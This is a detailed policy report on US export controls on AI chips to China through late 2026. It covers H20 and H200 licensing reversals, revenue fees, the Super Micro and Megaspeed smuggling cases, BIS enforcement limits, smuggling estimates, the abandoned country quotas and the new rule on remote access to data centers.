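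BIS closed the gap in April 2025 without publishing a new rule. American law lets it impose a requirement on one company by letter, and it wrote to NVIDIA that the H20 and any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed now needed a licence for China. NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for H20s and components it could no longer sell.

Three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration told NVIDIA that it could resume shipments. In August 2025 NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China in return for export licences. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Few H20s went to China under the arrangement, because the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying them.

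JD Supra (2026), a publisher of legal commentary, reports that on 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, for a 25% fee. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. In eight months the government went from stopping sales of a chip just under its technical limit to allowing sales of one at more than three times that limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. The 2023 limits stayed in place, and an H200 still needs a licence. BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Both ceilings are just above the MI325X's figures. BIS now included memory bandwidth in a published test for AI chips, though it did so to permit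 sales.

The relaxation came with conditions, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists:

- The exports may not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must follow export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers.
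- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.

BIS can verify the test and check the seller's shipment figures. It relies much more on what the buyer says about who uses the chips once they are in China.

Only exports from the United States qualify. Reexports, exports from other countries and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore go to the United States for testing before it can be sent to China, and the US government charges a 25% tariff when the chip enters the country. The government thus collects its share through an import tax, which the Constitution allows.

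Chipmakers may be able to design chips that meet the ceilings more easily than the government intended. NVIDIA's B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s, which exceed both ceilings. But it consists of two identical pieces of silicon, and a chip made from one of them, with half the memory, would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, within both ceilings. BIS could still refuse a licence for that chip, but the limit would then depend on an official's judgement of the application.

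### Beijing's own restrictions

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but NVIDIA had not yet delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The companies had pulled back after guidance from their own government. Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese chips, and it reportedly also feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had taken the detour through the United States that made the fee lawful.

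If all ten companies had bought their full allowance, they would have received 750,000 H200s, each of which counts as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese customers held about 1.12 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, so the licences could have increased that stock by about two thirds.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his statement also covered Hong Kong. Yet The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

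In August, China began allowing some chips in, deciding on each import separately. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, but that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. He put that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, more than the figure given in May.

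NVIDIA then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume. According to Reuters reports repeated in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

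The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. NVIDIA's figure of $2.4 billion for China would come to $4,000 per chip, and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. The company had reported almost no revenue from Chinese data centers earlier in the year. Either NVIDIA's figure for China left out most of the chips in Hong Kong, or there were far fewer than 600,000. Even when the government licenses chips one buyer at a time, nobody outside the companies and the two governments can say with much confidence how many there are.

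In early December 2026 the H200 and H20 were still eligible for licences, but NVIDIA was not shipping them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* confirms that Blackwell chips and the newer Rubin generation remained barred. NVIDIA had asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump has suggested such sales might be possible in two or three years. Blackwell will be more than four years old by then, whereas the H200 was about two when he approved it.

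### The argument over sales

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that the limits help the companies they are supposed to hold back. He says Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will buy Huawei's, giving Huawei the money and experience to improve its chips, which it can later sell to the rest of the world. He would rather they buy from NVIDIA, because they would then keep writing their software for its products and depend on an American supplier. Huang repeated much of this to Congress in December 2026, while accepting that national security should set some boundaries on sales. He has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026), so NVIDIA has an obvious financial interest in being allowed to sell there.

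Kessler made a similar argument for the January rule. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), he said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

Supporters of the limits argue that China is short of computing power, so each H200 lets a Chinese company train or run models that it otherwise could not, and that no seller can guarantee that the armed forces will not benefit. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that sales would boost Chinese industry and that withholding the chips was the right strategy. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he too has an interest in the outcome. Democrats in Congress called the H200 decision a huge mistake that would help China's military and economy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI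 Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

The two sides disagree mainly about what Chinese chipmakers lack. Huang is right if they lack customers, because a ban then gives them a protected market. But if they already sell everything they can make and lack advanced machinery and memory, a ban gives them few extra sales and leaves Chinese AI developers short of chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. Someone who agrees with him could still favour selling finished chips, but Huang's case weakens as the equipment controls become more effective.

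The events of 2026 count against Huang's prediction that sales would keep China dependent. Washington offered the H200, and Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers, even though Chinese internet companies wanted more computing power. China seems set on replacing NVIDIA whether or not the United States allows sales. The American limits may still have an effect, because Beijing can do without a chip that is two generations old but might respond differently to an offer of Blackwell or Rubin chips.

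### A limit that one government can waive

The government changed its decision on H20 sales twice, while the chip's TPP stayed at 2,368. NVIDIA could at first sell the chip freely, then could not, and then could again if it gave the government a share of the revenue. Nobody disputed the measurement. The government's reasons had little to do with the chip's performance, and some had little to do with AI.

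Trade was one of these reasons. Under the truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in 2025, the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. The fees also gave the government a financial stake in sales. Huang had access to Trump and had lobbied him for months before the H200 decision.

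BIS can undo a refusal more fully than an approval. If it refuses a licence in April and grants it in July, the buyer loses three months, but chips already shipped under a licence it later regrets will work in China for years. A government that often changes its mind will therefore let through more computing power than its average position suggests, unless the buyer's government turns the chips away, as China did with most of the H200s.

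The same discretion has advantages. Chips improve so quickly that officials need to be able to change the limits. BIS restricted the H20 with a single letter, while Congress would have had to pass a bill. Officials who can tighten a limit in a week can usually loosen it just as quickly.

Some members of Congress want to keep the Commerce Department's power to tighten chip export rules but restrict its power to loosen them. The department can currently allow or block chip exports without consulting Congress. The proposed AI Overwatch Act, which the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Jim Banks support, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing rule changes and make the rules harder to loosen, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It would also treat sales of advanced chips more like arms sales and let Congress block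 individual licences, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

The bill gained support in November 2026, when Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a woman whom American authorities were investigating for possibly helping Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied trying to spy on him, and NVIDIA reinstated him within the month. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reported that the company said on 30 November it would work with Congress and the administration on limits to the types and quantities of chips it exports. Lawmakers hoped to attach the AI Overwatch Act and several related bills to the annual defence bill, but none had become law by early December.

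## Smuggling cases and the record of enforcement

A licence rule does not stop a buyer who gets the chips through somebody else. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had diverted NVIDIA's AI chips, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He said the chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", at the end of a very complicated supply chain (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

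### The route from NVIDIA to the last buyer

Some customers buy chips directly from NVIDIA. Others buy finished servers from a builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, or go through a distributor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics as the main distributors. These distributors rarely sell to the final customer. They supply resellers, including many small ones around the world, so a chip may change owners several times before anyone uses it.

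The licence requirement still applies when the chip is abroad, so BIS can fine a foreign reseller up to twice the value of an unlicensed sale to China. A prison sentence is possible only if the Justice Department indicts the reseller and gets them into an American court, usually by extradition. In practice, American officials need the local government's help to inspect a foreign company's warehouse or books.

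The companies at the top of the supply chain carry much less risk. NVIDIA and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of diversion, and officials may infer it if a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

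A seller who notices a "red flag" must inquire before proceeding with the sale, and may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. Typical red flags are a buyer who will not say what the goods are for, or an order that does not fit the buyer's business. If there are no red flags, the seller may take the buyer's word.

Each company is responsible for checking its own customer, and no one at the top of the supply chain has to find out where the chips end up. A smuggler has to either keep red flags out of the paperwork or recruit the person who reviews it.

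### Super Micro and the replica servers

Prosecutors say something like the second method was used at Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around NVIDIA's chips. In March 2026 they charged three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor. In the alleged scheme, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, supposedly for customers in the region, and sent them on to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026), the scheme brought in about $2.5 billion in sales from 2024 onwards.

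A server with eight H100s has typically cost $300,000 to $400,000, so $2.5 billion would buy very roughly 50,000 to 67,000 chips. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the alleged front company provided one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. A twentieth of Super Micro's revenue for its fiscal years 2024 and 2025 is about $1.85 billion, out of about $37 billion. That is similar in size to the $2.5 billion, though the periods don't match exactly.

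The alleged scheme got past inspections. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the defendants put non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China, and gave the replicas manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm while the inspectors were there. An inspector who compares serial numbers with a shipping list would find no discrepancy. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the machines run, among other improvements.

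Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). A court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea is strong evidence of a scheme, but it does not prove the case against the other two, Liaw and Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the company's board, and Chang has not appeared in court.

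Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. In March the company said the alleged conduct broke its policies. It put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. In August it said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme and that it was working with investigators. NVIDIA said at the time of the indictment that strict compliance was a top priority and that unlawful diversion was "a losing proposition across the board".

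Taiwan has brought its own case, indicting nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents that concealed illegal exports of AI servers to China. The nine include a senior NVIDIA manager and two Super Micro employees, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). If the allegations in both countries are true, the red-flag system failed partly because people inside the selling companies helped the smugglers.

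### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a much less certain case, because prosecutors had announced no charges against the company by early December 2026. The Singapore-based company rents out computing power and began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. According to Shilov's article *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which is based on a New York Times investigation of October 2025, Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on NVIDIA processors.

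Megaspeed put its chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centers, where Chinese customers could use them over a network. That was not necessarily illegal. It would have been illegal to send the chips on to China without a licence. Under the 2023 rule, it would also have been illegal for Megaspeed to buy them without a licence if it had a Chinese parent company.

In September 2024, American officials visited a data center in Malaysia that belonged to Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix and found some of the chips still in their boxes, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese news site's summary of the same investigation. The officials suspected that the chips might be going on to China but had no firm evidence. NVIDIA replied that it had confirmed that Megaspeed was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders, and that it had found no sign of diversion.

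The Commerce and Justice Departments gave their own account of the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement in November 2026, which ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) summarises. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police checked the company's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, who ran it and is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side.

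The New York Times has reported that large shipments of NVIDIA chips still reached Speedmatrix for eight months after the "no sell" listing. They allegedly included H200s and Blackwell chips, supplied either by NVIDIA itself or through third parties. NVIDIA replied that the Commerce Department had permitted it to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded Commerce's letters to NVIDIA about the company.

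Those letters are directly relevant to the knowledge standard. If Commerce warned NVIDIA that Megaspeed was probably diverting chips, NVIDIA can hardly say it saw no red flags. NVIDIA has a much better defence if Commerce approved the shipments, and Commerce would then have more to explain about its own role.

In his testimony, Huang said that NVIDIA's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the list after some inspections of shipments were blocked. He had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but NVIDIA was still investigating. Huang also said that, to his knowledge, NVIDIA had never sold controlled chips to a customer it believed was diverting or would divert them, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*.

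A seller can have "knowledge" in the legal sense without believing that a customer is a smuggler, because awareness of a high probability of smuggling is enough. A blocked inspection is a red flag that should lead to further inquiries. Putting the customer on a "no sell" list is a reasonable response if the list also stops sales to subsidiaries and through resellers.

At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. She said some of them were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She was relying on press reports that no court has tested.

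Megaspeed says its business is lawful, that it complies with American export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Singapore has investigated whether anyone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia has also opened an inquiry.

### Jensen Huang's resignation

In October 2025, The New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of NVIDIA chips. The company said it complied with the law, and NVIDIA said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

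NVIDIA's board reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO on 23 November. President Trump had called for his return and took credit for the decision, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he had never shared sensitive company information with Alice Huang and did not believe she was a spy. The affair gives investigators a reason to ask whether NVIDIA treated Megaspeed as strictly as it would have treated another customer, but it is not evidence that any chips went to China.

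### Treasury against Commerce

NVIDIA's "no sell" list binds only NVIDIA. Only the government can restrict every seller, by putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exports of American technology to a listed company need a licence, which the department will probably refuse. Commerce listed Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). They were the first companies Commerce had added since October 2025, and the move came seventeen months after NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its own list.

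Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay. According to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026), he said that Treasury, State, the Department of War and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen". He also questioned whether NVIDIA had made a robust effort to avoid selling to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies".

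The joint statement was Commerce's main public answer. It gave the dates of the investigation and credited Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the work, but the dates do not explain why Commerce waited so long to list the company. Trump himself suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The Senate committee expects Lutnick to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not.

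Officials can list a company without showing that it committed a crime. They need only reasonable cause to believe that it poses a significant risk to national security, so a lack of proof would not justify the delay. Prosecutors sometimes prefer to wait to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025. If Trump is right about the reason, Commerce withheld an enforcement measure to protect a trade truce, just as the government had earlier changed chip licence decisions for trade reasons.

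Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "the lack of enforcement of export controls" the real scandal, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony* (2026). The government did take broader action on 16 November, issuing a rule on overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies.

### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The best-known estimate, from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because Grunewald and Fist had to infer the number from indirect evidence, such as reports about individual smuggling networks.

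*لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the New York Times investigation, cites unnamed experts who thought smuggling networks had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of restricted chips. It gives neither the method behind this estimate nor the period it covers, so the figure has little support.

If the chips smuggled in 2024 were on average about as fast as an H100, the median estimate of 140,000 chips would add an eighth to the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted for Chinese customers. A total of 10,000 chips would add less than 1%, and 300,000 would add more than a quarter.

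The Super Micro case makes the low end of the range harder to believe. If the prosecutors' figure of $2.5 billion is right and a fifth of that trade took place in 2024, it would have amounted to at least 10,000 chips that year, and other networks were also active.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on barred Blackwell chips, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented those chips in another country, so the models alone cannot show how many chips smugglers brought into China.

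### Other prosecutions

Six investigations of semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration have involved 17 defendants, according to the joint statement reported in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The table compares the Super Micro case with three others. The Texas and Florida entries come from Justice Department announcements in late 2025. The chip numbers for the first three cases are again based on an assumed price of $300,000 to $400,000 for an eight-chip server.

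| Case | Alleged or admitted quantity | Rough number of chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, March 2026 | about $2.5 billion | 50,000 to 67,000 | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant who has not appeared |
| California man, October 2026 | more than $300 million | 6,000 to 8,000 | Charged, faces up to 20 years in prison |
| Hao Global, Texas, December 2025 | at least $160 million, including attempted exports | 3,200 to 4,300 | The company and its owner pleaded guilty |
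| Four defendants in Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s, plus two shipments that agents stopped | 400 | Charges announced |

The four cases together cover roughly 60,000 to 80,000 chips over about three years, most of them in the Super Micro case. If Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is right, that is about half of what smugglers moved in 2024 alone. At the low end of their range, prosecutors have found most of the trade, and at the high end only a small part of it. The record of prosecutions is not enough to determine which is true, because more cases may mean better enforcement or more smuggling.

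Under the Export Control Reform Act, a criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The joint statement also claims that monetary penalties in export control cases have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. This apparently can't refer to total penalties, because BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, under Biden, and 18 times that is more than $5 billion. The claim also covers all export control cases, so it is weak evidence about chip cases.

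### What BIS has to work with

BIS had fewer than 600 employees in the mid-2020s and about a dozen export control officers abroad. In 2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, where most of the suspected diversion took place. The agency reported about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide for fiscal 2023, in which officials visit a buyer to confirm that it has the goods and uses them as declared. These checks cover every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals.

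If the officers abroad had made all of those visits themselves, each would have made two or three a week. Agents from the United States made some of them, but an official would still rarely have had time to test thousands of servers.

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal 2025, and the Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. The alleged Super Micro scheme was worth more than five times the requested amount. Avellar and Grunewald do not expect the increase to be enough even if Congress approves it, and they describe the agency's technology as outdated. They therefore favour checks that exporters or accredited private auditors could carry out.

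More officers would have helped with the replica servers but made less difference with Megaspeed, because BIS had already visited its Malaysian data center in September 2024 and found chips in boxes. The United States had a suspect and a company to list, but took another two years to list it. Punishing a smuggler in court afterwards does not undo the computing a Chinese company has already done.

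### How much the leak matters

The controls make chips harder to get. A Chinese company that could order from NVIDIA would not need a front company in another country, insiders at the seller or a warehouse full of replicas, or have to trust people who risk 20 years in prison. These workarounds cost money and limit how much one network can move before somebody notices. Even several hundred thousand smuggled chips a year is small next to the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google alone owned at the end of 2025.

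The median estimate for the number of chips smuggled in 2024 is 140,000, which is a lot for a single training run. The largest AI site in the world in August 2024 had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. Many of the smuggled chips probably went in small lots to different buyers, who could not easily combine them. But if the Super Micro allegations are true, one front company supplied enough for a cluster not much smaller than the largest of 2024.

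The export controls limit China's total stock of chips fairly well, but they do little to prevent any one Chinese developer from assembling a large cluster. Better inspections could reduce smuggling, but only if officials in Washington act on what the inspectors find.

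## Limits on the number of chips: country quotas and the 2026 data center rule

Until 2025, American rules limited the performance of each exported chip but not the number of chips. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy 100,000 H100s without a licence and, as many companies understood the law, rent all of them to customers in China. BIS has since written two rules to limit quantity. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave most countries a quota, but the government abandoned it two days before companies had to comply. A November 2026 rule, now in force, limits how much computing power foreign data centers may supply to companies from China and other restricted countries.

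### A quota for most of the world

The Biden administration issued the quotas a week before it left office, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Exporters would need a licence to send the more powerful of the chips covered by the 2023 test, such as the H100, to any country, with exceptions that depended mainly on where the buyer was based.

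BIS sorted countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy as many chips as they wanted if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough of them to train a very large model. The existing restrictions stayed in place for China and the other countries under American arms embargoes, and for Macau. All other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), received a quota.

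BIS wrote the limits in TPP. The last column below divides them by the H100's 15,824.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One country's ordinary buyers, total for 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| One small buyer, each year, without a licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| One trusted local operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
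| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, gives the country quota as 50,000 chips, which is correct only for the H100 and chips of equal performance. A country that bought NVIDIA's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, would have reached its quota at roughly 22,000 chips.

An exporter had to attach a firm purchase order to each licence application. BIS would normally approve applications until a country's licensed chips reached 790 million TPP, and refuse them after that. In most of these countries the quota far exceeded planned purchases, but for a few it was very small. Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the new rule, that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years. A thousand H100s need about one megawatt,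 so three gigawatts would power about three million H100s, or sixty times the quota, although much of the capacity serves ordinary computing.

Small orders offered a way around the quota. A buyer of up to 1,700 H100s a year needed no licence, and BIS planned to count only the chips it had licensed, so these apparently would not have counted. Ten companies in one country, each buying the maximum for three years, could have doubled the country's supply. Each would have had to buy directly, not through a distributor, and certify that it was within the limit.

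Trusted data center operators received much more generous terms if they met BIS's security requirements. An operator from the allied group could build almost anywhere if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power inside the group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States. Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the 7% limit would have allowed it about 350,000 in a single quota country, seven times that country's own quota. Operators from quota countries could also apply, and received a separate limit for each country, which rose over time.

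BIS intended the rising limits to stay about twelve months behind the clusters that developers used for the most advanced models. The limit for the third quarter of 2025 was 80,000 H100s, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for the largest site in August 2024. But by June 2025 the largest site had reached about 300,000, and the limit would not have passed that figure until 2027. The gap would have grown to about a year and a half because the industry built faster than BIS expected.

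BIS also decided that chips would stop counting towards a limit once their owner had lost, scrapped, moved or resold them. This makes sense for broken hardware, but a company that had smuggled its chips to China could have reported them lost and bought replacements, unless BIS could find out where they were.

The last part of the rule covered AI models. BIS required a licence to export the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and would normally refuse licences for exports outside the allied group. It argued that a single theft would be enough to cause lasting harm, because weights can be copied and sent anywhere instantly. Published weights were exempt. So was any model less capable than the best published one, because an adversary could already download the better model. The rule placed no new restrictions on using models over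 the internet, even the most advanced ones.

### The argument over the quotas

BIS defended worldwide licensing by pointing to Chinese companies that had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without restrictions. Patel added that Chinese companies were also renting chips, and named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He said Chinese companies accounted for much of Malaysia's new capacity. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, described a large NVIDIA cluster at the Malaysian company YTL, across the street from a data center run by the Chinese company GDS. He thought the rule also addressed whether, in the longer term, the United States should want very large AI facilities built in countries such as Kazakhstan.

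A quota would also have given governments a reason to prevent smuggling, since every chip that leaked to China would have left fewer for their own companies. The provision on lost and resold chips would have weakened that incentive.

On the day the administration announced the rule, Ned Finkle, NVIDIA's vice-president for government affairs, called it "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers without making the United States safer. Microsoft, which could have qualified as a trusted operator, later argued that the quotas would push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers.

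The quotas also split the European Union, placing ten members in the allied group and seventeen outside it, although goods move freely among all of them. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič responded that the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. They described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, also complained about its quota.

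Microsoft's argument depends on whether a country that ran out of quota could have bought comparable chips elsewhere. In early 2025 it mostly could not, because Huawei had few advanced chips to export. A government planning a data center for the 2030s might still have preferred a supplier that did not limit its purchases. The European complaint is harder to answer, because the risk of smuggling through Poland is not obviously greater than through Spain, and BIS did not publish an assessment of each country.

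### The end of the quotas and the deal with the UAE

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged relations with other countries (Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, 2025). It also promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The replacement took eighteen months.

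The older limits on chips for China stayed in force. BIS also warned suppliers about cloud companies that trained models for Chinese customers, because the models might be used for weapons programmes or military intelligence. Suppliers had to investigate that risk, but the warning did not ban commercial renting.

The administration negotiated chip exports with the UAE instead of applying a quota. Trump visited Abu Dhabi the week BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the country import 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year, most of them for American companies. That is ten times the number of H100s the UAE could have imported over three years under its quota. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's newest Blackwell chips to the Emirati company G42. At about 54,000 TPP each, 35,000 chips have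 a total TPP of about 1.9 billion, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed for all the country's ordinary buyers combined.

Since July 2026, BIS's policy has been to approve most licences for the UAE, and shipments need no licence if the buyer and every user are on an approved list, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The UAE therefore has no published limit on the number of chips, and BIS decides which companies are on the list.

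On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance clarifying that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences to buy chips wherever they were, as they had since 2023, Tolomia (2026) reported for the news site Quartz. They could still rent computing power from data centers they did not own.

### The data center rule

BIS tried to close that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) linked the rule's timing to the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026),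 took this as a sign that the government had been divided over whether to issue it.

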